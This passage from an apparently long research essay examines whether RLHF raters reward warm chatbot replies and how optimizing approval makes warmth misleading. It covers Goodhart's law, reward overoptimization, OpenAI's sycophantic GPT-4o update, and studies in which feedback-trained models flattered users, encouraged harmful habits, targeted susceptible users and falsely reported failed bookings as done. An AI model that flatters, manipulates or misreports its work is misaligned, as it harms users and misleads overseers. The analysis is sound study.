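Cheng, Lee and colleagues also tested 11 models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* restated this as a chatbot being 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user. The paper's charts suggest a larger difference. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the charts label each model with its difference from that baseline. These differences average 48. If they are percentage points, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time, whereas a 48% relative increase would put the figure at only about 58%.

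The headline number is probably an average in percentage points, although the paper's wording suggests otherwise. On Reddit posts where the human baseline was 0%, models sided with the user in 51% of cases, and a relative increase over zero is undefined. Models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49.

Even then, the 87% excludes some replies. For advice requests and harmful actions, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user did. The typical model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 requests for advice. On its own, the high rate is also weak evidence about raters, because models might agree for reasons unrelated to ratings. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that showing a model a profile of its user can increase inappropriate agreement without further training.

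### Warm wording with the same content

The most direct test of whether raters prefer a warm tone is a smaller part of the *Science* study. In the first experiment, with 804 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied the style of each reply separately from its verdict. They had GPT-4o keep the content of the replies but make them sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you". If raters reward a warm tone for its own sake, they should have rated the friendly versions higher in quality.

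After correction for multiple comparisons, the friendlier style had no significant effect on participants' ratings of quality or their willingness to use the AI again. Moral trust was higher with the friendlier style, but the increase was smaller when the reply took the participant's side. One possible explanation is that friendliness reassures people who have just been criticized, and people who were told they were right don't need reassuring.

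This result is a serious difficulty for the premise, because the experiment varied the tone while holding the help constant. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people recognized a warmer assistant as warmer without trusting it more. But the result does not rule out a small effect. The estimate for taking the participant's side had a margin of error of about a third of a point in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one or two tenths due to style. Participants also rated only one reply each, whereas raters in training usually compare two side by side. If the two are otherwise equally good, a slight preference for the friendlier one could decide the vote.

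By contrast, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT* that people often prefer the less human-like reply. They measured how human-like a text sounds, meaning whether it seems to come from a particular individual or from a more general, abstract source. To do this, they used a language model to estimate whether the text is more typical of a speaker with an animate pronoun, such as "she", or an inanimate one, such as "it".

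A reply can sound human without being warm, as an insult can. But many of the phrases that make a chatbot friendly, such as "I'm so happy for you", also make it sound human. Someone who wants a recipe or a fix for a broken spreadsheet may find these phrases distracting. Raters could therefore prefer warmth in conversations about personal troubles and be indifferent to it or dislike it elsewhere, and an average over all conversations would hide the difference.

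When voters compare existing replies, they respond to the whole reply, and a model that writes warmly may be better or worse in other ways. In 2025, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis that controls for sentiment when it ranks models. Such controls can separate measured tone from a model's general quality, but they can't remove differences that nobody measured. If cheerful replies also tend to be more complete, some of the effect of completeness could still be attributed to cheerfulness. A stronger test would rewrite replies to many kinds of request so that only the tone changes, then count how often raters prefer each version.

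### The state of the people who rate

The same rater might also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could shift what raters prefer. A person who has spent hours reading upsetting material might respond more strongly to a reply that begins with reassurance. The reward model would then reflect the rater's condition as well as the reply.

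They express this by letting the reward depend on the rater's state $s$. The preference that a reward model learns is an average over the states in which people made their judgments:

$$\bar{p}(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Suppose rested raters are indifferent between a warm reply and an equally useful plain one, but strained raters choose the warm one 70% of the time. If strained raters make 30% of the judgments, the warm reply wins 56% overall, which gives it a lead of about 0.24 in reward. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would only make the 56% estimate more precise. Checking whether raters agree would not help much either, because people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction.

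Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and an audit that could look for signs of the bias in publicly available models, but they have not shown that the bias exists. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who label harmful content, and that there is less about people who rank chatbot replies. Some workers may do both jobs, so strain from labeling could carry over into ranking. For now, the proposal is a reason to record raters' working conditions, but it is not evidence that raters reward warmth.

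### What remains of the premise

There is little evidence that raters reward a warm tone in general. The best controlled test found no detectable increase in rated quality from friendlier wording, and people often prefer replies that sound less human. The evidence therefore doesn't show that chatbots are friendly because raters generally prefer friendliness. Developers may have asked for it, or raters may value it in the conversations where it helps.

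The premise that raters reward warmth has more support if warmth means whatever makes a reply seem well-meaning, as it does here. People who were told they were right rated the AI's morality and its replies more highly, even when most outside observers thought those people were wrong. Chatbot Arena voters showed a similar preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. In these settings, raters rewarded the appearance of goodwill beyond the help that came with it, but that appearance came more from agreement than from tone. Validation of feelings falls somewhere between agreement and tone, and no study here separates sympathy that helps users from sympathy that only pleases them.

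The premise also depends on who rates and what they are asked to do. Training on ratings like those in Community Alignment would give a model almost no general push toward agreement, and would slightly favor disagreement with invalid moral claims. A model judge with a badly written rubric could reward deference that most people would reject. The argument therefore has to be made for a particular source of ratings and kind of conversation. Where the preference exists, it is usually small, so its importance depends on how much optimization can amplify it.

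## How optimizing ratings weakens the cue

A slight preference among raters can change a model a great deal. In the earlier case, raters preferred the friendlier of two equally useful replies 60% of the time, which gave it a reward lead of 0.41. If 40% of the base policy's replies are warm, mild optimization against that reward raises the share to 50%, and strong optimization raises it to about 97%, even though the raters' preference stays at 60%.

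### How a preference grows

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each reply's base probability by a weight $e^{\beta r}$, which grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Dividing by $Z_\beta(x)$, the average weight under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, a warm reply's weight is $e^{0.41\beta}$ times a plain one's, or about $1.5^\beta$. The odds of a warm reply therefore rise from 40:60 to 1:1 when $\beta$ is 1, and to about 38:1 when $\beta$ is 10.

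Let $g$ be any feature of a reply, such as 1 if it is warm and 0 if it is plain. The feature's average under the new policy is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z_\beta$. Subtracting the base average of $g$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta}$$

So a feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the weight among the base policy's own replies. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in a yes-or-no feature with base share $p$ is approximately

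$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of replies with and without the feature. Under weak optimization, then, warmth grows if warm replies have the higher mean reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the example gives a rise of about one percentage point. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always or almost never gives warm replies, and in those cases there is little for optimization to amplify.

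When optimization is strong, mean rewards no longer determine whether a behavior becomes more common, because exponential weights favor rare replies with very high scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which stronger optimization reverses the direction of the change. To illustrate, suppose that replies agreeing with the user always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred, which earns 10. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.1, so weak optimization makes it more common. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.39, the few excellent corrections raise the average weight of corrections above that of agreement, and agreement becomes less common than it was in the base policy. Warmth would follow the same pattern if the highest-scoring replies to a question were plain.

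Best-of-$N$ selection works similarly, with a different weight. If $U$ is the share of base replies that score no higher than a given reply, the change in a feature's average is $N$ times the feature's covariance with $U^{N-1}$. With 16 candidates, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as common as before, and a reply with a median score almost never appears.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

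The analysis so far takes the reward as given. To explain where a gap in mean reward comes from, Shapira and colleagues compare replies that agree with a user's false belief with replies that correct it. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, this average equals the gap in mean reward.

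Agreement can win most comparisons even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so bad that they each have a 1% chance. Agreement still wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimization would reduce agreement. Win rates like those that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in preference datasets are therefore not enough to predict whether optimization will make a model agree more or less.

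Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second cause is important, the bias should be worst when people rate replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

In one study, researchers measured how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, and added either a user's mistaken guess or a user's challenge to an earlier answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The corrections had the higher mean reward on most prompts, but the agreeing replies had it on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7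 billion parameters.

Next they had another model answer the same prompts and used a reward model to pick the best of $N$ replies. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, this result confirms the mathematics more than it predicts what happens in a commercial training run. Separately, the answering model was more sycophantic across all the prompts after RLHF than before.

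Style may account for some of the gap. The researchers produced the agreeing replies by instructing a model to make supporting the user its top priority, and the corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. They did not control for length or sentiment, so the experiment can't separate a reward for agreement from a reward for the friendly tone that came with it. They acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to an "encouraging" style.

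### Four kinds of reply

Shapira and colleagues model agreement with false beliefs. Their covariance formula also holds for warmth, but applying their result to warmth is an extension. Agreement with a false belief is always a fault, so users are worse off whenever it increases. A warm reply, however, may be excellent, so we can't yet tell whether warm replies remain better than plain ones just because optimization makes them more common.

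In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reply is sound if it serves the user and unsound if it doesn't. In the base policy, 30% of replies are warm and sound, 10% are warm and unsound, 30% are plain and sound, and 30% are plain and unsound. The odds that a reply is sound are 3 to 1 if it is warm and even if it is plain, so the odds ratio linking warmth to soundness is 3.

Raters could reward warmth in two ways. They might reward warmth and soundness separately, here with 1 point each, so that a reply with both earns 2. Or they might accept warmth as a substitute for soundness, so that a reply with either or both earns 1 point and a reply with neither earns nothing.

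| | Base policy | Separate bonuses, $\beta = \ln 3$ | Substitutes, $\beta = \ln 3$ | Substitutes, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and sound | 30% | 64.3% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Warm and unsound | 10% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Plain and sound | 30% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Plain and unsound | 30% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Warm replies that are sound | 75% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Plain replies that are sound | 50% | 75% | 75% | 88% |
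| **Odds ratio** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.41 |

If warmth and soundness earn separate bonuses, the odds ratio stays at 3 however strong the optimization is, because the weight for warmth multiplies sound and unsound warm replies alike and cancels. If warmth substitutes for soundness, the ratio becomes $3e^{-\beta}$. Warmth and soundness are no longer associated when $\beta$ is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, and above that a plain reply is more likely to be sound than a warm one.

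In general, optimization multiplies the odds ratio by

$$\exp\big(\beta\,[\text{bonus for warmth in sound replies} - \text{bonus for warmth in unsound replies}]\big)$$

To break the link between warm replies and sound ones, warmth must therefore raise ratings more for bad replies than for good ones. A general liking for warmth is not enough. Warmth can have this effect if it hides faults from the rater, who might mark down a brusque answer for a wrong date but miss the same error in an answer that began by sympathizing. If raters rewarded warmth only in good replies, the link would grow stronger.

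We don't yet know whether warmth hides faults from real raters. In the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the friendlier style raised moral trust more for the sounder replies, meaning those that sided with the forum. This hints at the opposite, although developers don't train on moral trust.

The table also shows that a cue can fail while replies improve overall. In the substitutes case, the share of sound replies rises from 60% to 75%, then to 81%. Warm replies don't get worse, but optimization removes plain, unsound replies because nothing about them pleases the rater, so the plain replies that remain are mostly sound.

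The cancellation depends on the exponential weights of the ideal RLHF policy, and best-of-$N$ selection weights replies differently. With the same two separate bonuses and four candidates, 93% of the winning warm replies are sound, compared with 96% of the winning plain ones. A plain reply that beats three others has usually won because it was sound, whereas a warm one may have won because it was warm. Best-of-$N$ selection can therefore reverse the link between warmth and soundness even when warmth doesn't hide flaws. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so it might also fail to preserve the link exactly.

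The separate bonuses also raise the share of warm replies from 40% to 71%. If every developer's training does this, models become hard to tell apart by warmth, as in the earlier example with Bayes' rule, even if the link between warmth and intent within each model is intact.

A fixed penalty on warmth would not repair the link either. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement: during training, subtract an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief, where

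$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. They prove that this holds agreement to its base rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. They have not tried it in training, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A similar penalty on warmth would make warm replies rarer, but it would reduce sound and unsound ones by the same factor. In the substitutes case the odds ratio would still be $3e^{-\beta}$. To restore it, developers would have to help raters find the faults.

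### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In RLHF, the goal is to serve the user well and the measure is the rating, which warmth can raise.

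The **regressional** form occurs because an imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest values also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Whenever raters like warmth for its own sake, the best-rated replies will be somewhat better than average and also somewhat warmer than their quality warrants. This explains excess warmth, but it need not weaken the link between warm replies and sound ones, as the separate bonuses show.

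The harm from the error depends on how often it is extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. Goodhart's law is weak if the discrepancy follows a normal distribution. But if it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top values of the measure, higher values correspond to lower values of the goal. For chatbots, the worrying case would be a small number of replies that please raters far more than their merit warrants.

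In the **extremal** form, optimization pushes a system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The replies raters compared may have ranged from cold to friendly, and the friendlier ones may also have been more attentive. A reward model that learned from those comparisons to score warmer replies higher could give its highest scores to gushing replies unlike any the raters saw. This is the form the KL penalty guards against. *Embedded Agency* describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases.

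In the simplest **causal** case, someone changes the measure directly without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters students' grades. If training teaches a model to produce kind phrases without changing how it treats people, the causal form fits best. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a shared cause. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises students' scores on two tests, and the scores then correlate less because students differ less in a skill that affects both.

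That second version of decoupling can occur even if optimists are right that training a trait changes a model's other behavior. Suppose a single disposition produces both a warm manner and good conduct, and training strengthens it in every model. Users would be better off, but any remaining differences in warmth between models would come from other influences, so warmth would be weaker evidence of which model to trust.

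In the **adversarial** form, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A developer who made a model friendlier to climb a leaderboard based on public votes would also fit, as would Cotra's Schemer, a model that behaves well in training to protect some other aim. The other forms are enough to explain an ordinary language model whose parameters drift toward high-scoring replies, because it has no plan to exploit anyone.

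### When a good proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a stricter test for reward hacking. It counts a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the behavior of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

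Their traffic example shows why both parts are needed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. When they optimized average speed in a simulator, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average speed by keeping the highway clear, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation observed in their driving did not hold for the optimized cars.

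Laidlaw and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy's true score was 16.37. Optimizing the proxy with no penalty for leaving the base policy reduced that score to 9.16, while the best setting of the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A penalty based on the $\chi^2$ divergence did slightly better, at 16.94. Compared with KL, it penalizes replies much more heavily when the base policy would hardly ever give them.

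The substitutes case above contains no reward hacking by this definition. The reward correlates with soundness at 0.80 under the base policy, and optimizing it makes the replies sounder. Warmth still loses its value as a cue and then becomes misleading, but a developer who checked only whether training had improved the model's service would miss this.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, were the first to systematically measure how much optimization a reward model can take before it becomes unreliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized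 a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and on the method. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. It returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, and any further optimization would count as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The researchers chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

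Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues showed that regressional error alone, if normally distributed, could slow the rise in the gold score but never reverse it, so the decline requires heavier-tailed errors or one of the other forms. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn this may depend on their training settings.

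The same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second of the two formulas also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the starting policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Warm phrasing may be another such feature, but the study did not measure it.

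Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization extra data makes safe. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Past the point where $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks making the model worse. The returns on data are small: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

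These measurements concern the gap between what raters prefer and what the reward model has learned about their preferences. More comparisons narrow that gap. Shapira and colleagues assume there is no gap, with unlimited data and a perfectly fitted reward, and find that sycophancy still grows whenever raters favor agreement strongly enough. A gold model that rewarded warmth as raters do would not reveal the problem, because its score could keep rising while replies grew warmer and warmth became worse evidence of good service.

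## Is approval the cause? What happens when the reward changes

If ratings favor warmth, training on them will make a model warmer. That doesn't prove ratings are why chatbots are warm or agreeable, because a model could have picked up both habits from human writing, or its developer could have asked for them. One test is to change the reward and see whether the behavior changes. OpenAI unintentionally ran this test in April 2025 on a model that hundreds of millions of people used. Two groups of researchers have run it deliberately on much smaller models.

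### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised "subtle changes to the way it responds". The new version was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

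OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, which reflect whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the model draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

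Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but individually harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 points above agreement with a mistaken user, and two new signals each favor agreement by 0.2. Corrections still lead by 0.1 if only one new signal is added, but agreement leads by 0.1 if both are, and optimization then starts to make the model more sycophantic.

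OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the launch, but its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI chose its users' approval over its testers' impressions and launched the model.

Approval therefore influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the result. Choosing between finished models with an A/B test resembles best-of-$N$ selection, except that the candidates are whole models instead of replies. OpenAI had made such a choice before, in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer and admitted that it couldn't yet describe exactly how the replies differed.

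By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the new version was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The model became sycophantic after the update, and the older version was more balanced, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. It is much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data caused it, because the rollback removed every change at once. OpenAI's accounts describe no training run that left out only the thumbs-up data. The company says only that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable replies and "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

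OpenAI's two accounts also differ on how new the thumbs signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and presents thumbs data as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The longer account calls it an additional signal introduced in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward and considered it risky. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, such as choosing training examples, but neither account explains this.

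The episode fits the claim that rewarding approval makes a model more sycophantic when nothing outweighs that reward. It also gives some reason to doubt the argument's fourth premise, that nothing else in training restores the link between warmth and intent. If OpenAI is right, another reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until April. An imperfect signal could be useful in this way as long as it kept enough weight relative to the others.

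### Demand for warmth after GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some subscribers wanted the old model back, and by August 8 the company had agreed to let Plus subscribers keep it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so these users weren't asking for that version.

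OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier because users had found it too formal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as promising small touches such as "Good question" and reporting no rise in sycophancy in its internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a model that was "warmer by default". In one of the company's examples, a stressed user asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 goes straight into a list, while GPT-5.1 opens with "I've got you, Ron". Both suggest breathing exercises, calm music, stretching and a few minutes outdoors.

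The same release expanded a menu of styles, including Friendly and Efficient, and OpenAI began testing a setting for how warm ChatGPT's replies should be. In January 2026, the company made GPT-5.2 more conversational by changing its system prompt. By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people liked GPT-4o's manner, because OpenAI had restored the model for subscribers and had made its successors warmer.

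Users' approval clearly influenced how warm ChatGPT became in these months, but not necessarily through a reward model. People complained, and the company decided to change the product. A system prompt can change the tone without further training. In that case, the friendliness is evidence only about the instructions, as with the scripted call-center apology.

### Models that learned from simulated users

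An experiment can isolate the effect of the reward, which the GPT-4o episode did not. Williams, Carroll and colleagues took small models that already had safety training and then rewarded them only for pleasing users. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they repeated the experiment on three Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models all date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading assistants of 2026.

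Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round of training, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They used this method in four settings:

- People described a harmful habit to a therapy chatbot and hoped for encouragement.
- People asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, for the first time.
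- People asked an assistant to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the error.
- People asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and theft. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and said it was proud of her. The booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. In the political setting, the model was sycophantic from the start and became more so.

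Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users in the therapy setting. Notes in the prompt described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and only the first group rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when that group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

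The model could learn which users to influence without being told that they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned that users who liked red would reward encouragement. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be influenced and in 20% of conversations with the other users.

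Here warmth goes with good treatment for most users, but not for a few. An independent user who found this chatbot kind and sensible would be right about how it treated them, but wrong to recommend it to a more dependent friend. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because after training with users of whom 2% were susceptible, the model scored no differently on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks than it had before.

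The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved benchmark scores but barely reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model learned from them. With that filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of traveling instead, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

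When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Either way, the model's stated concern for the user was no better evidence of its intent than a warm reply.

Under the decoupling argument, a model can become warmer while its intent stays the same. But these models changed whose interests they served, and the change sometimes spread to other settings. One that had learned to steer people toward risky choices also lied consistently about bookings, though it had not been trained in that setting. Optimizing for approval can therefore worsen a model's intent as well as make its manner less informative about that intent.

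The experiment can't show how common this is in commercial chatbots, because the researchers wrote the susceptible users themselves. They acknowledge that some of the setup is unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and simulated users who always have a good experience after taking a harmful risk. They also note that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. But the experiment does establish that approval can be a sufficient cause, because models that had behaved almost entirely well became harmful when they were rewarded for what users liked.

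### When people give their approval

A user may approve of a reply on first reading and regret it a week later. In Arbital's *Approval-directed agents*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a machine called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

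Like RLHF, this proposal relies on approval, but of a more careful kind. Hugh might enjoy hearing that his business plan is brilliant and then, after an afternoon with the accounts, wish that Arthur had mentioned the rent. If Arthur predicts that second judgment well, it gains nothing by flattering him. Considered ratings are rarer and harder to collect than quick ones, so a developer who wants to train on them has to predict most of them. The developer also has to decide what counts as considering something at length. And however long Hugh reflects, he can't account for a fact he never sees, such as a booking error hidden in a tool's output.

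*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different remedy, showing raters what happened next. The main experiment simulated an online shop where each customer had a requirement and talked to an assistant about three products. Only the assistant could see a full table of the products' features. The customer then bought one of the products or none and rated the assistant. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, while the assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, even older and smaller than most of the models discussed here. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested the assistants on 1,200 further examples.

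In one version, customers gave their ratings as soon as the conversation ended, while in the other they first learned how the purchase had turned out. The researchers also scored how well each customer had done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when a $1,000 model would have done scored 0.8.

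With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their real outcomes got steadily worse. The average outcome eventually fell below zero, which means customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and real outcomes rose together, and the average outcome was positive. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three available had that resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

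Liang and colleagues explain the result by separating what the customer believes from what is true. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the actual state of the world, including what the television can do. Let $U(s,z)$ be the value to the customer of whatever they go on to do. In simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

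Here $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the customer believes about the world after talking to the assistant, and $P$ is the simulator's estimate, which doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed. An assistant can raise the immediate value just by making the customer more hopeful, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better choice. The simulator can make mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, because its words don't affect the simulated facts.

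The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and hindsight-trained models also did better in an online study with human participants. On tests outside the shop setting, which measured truthfulness and related problems, models trained in the shop on immediate ratings got worse, while the hindsight-trained models improved.

This is a cleaner causal test than the GPT-4o episode, because the models and the source of approval stayed the same and only the timing of the approval changed. But Liang and colleagues didn't measure warmth, and a customer who knows how a purchase turned out may still prefer a charming assistant. Hindsight should remove the advantage of charm that hides a fault. In the earlier example of four kinds of reply, warmth might keep its own bonus but could no longer substitute for soundness.

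After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when a chatbot recommends a television, because people find out what they bought. It would help less when people never discover that the advice was bad. For example, if a chatbot wrongly took someone's side in a quarrel with a friend, as in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, that person might lose the friendship and blame the friend instead of the advice.

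### Other reasons a chatbot might be warm

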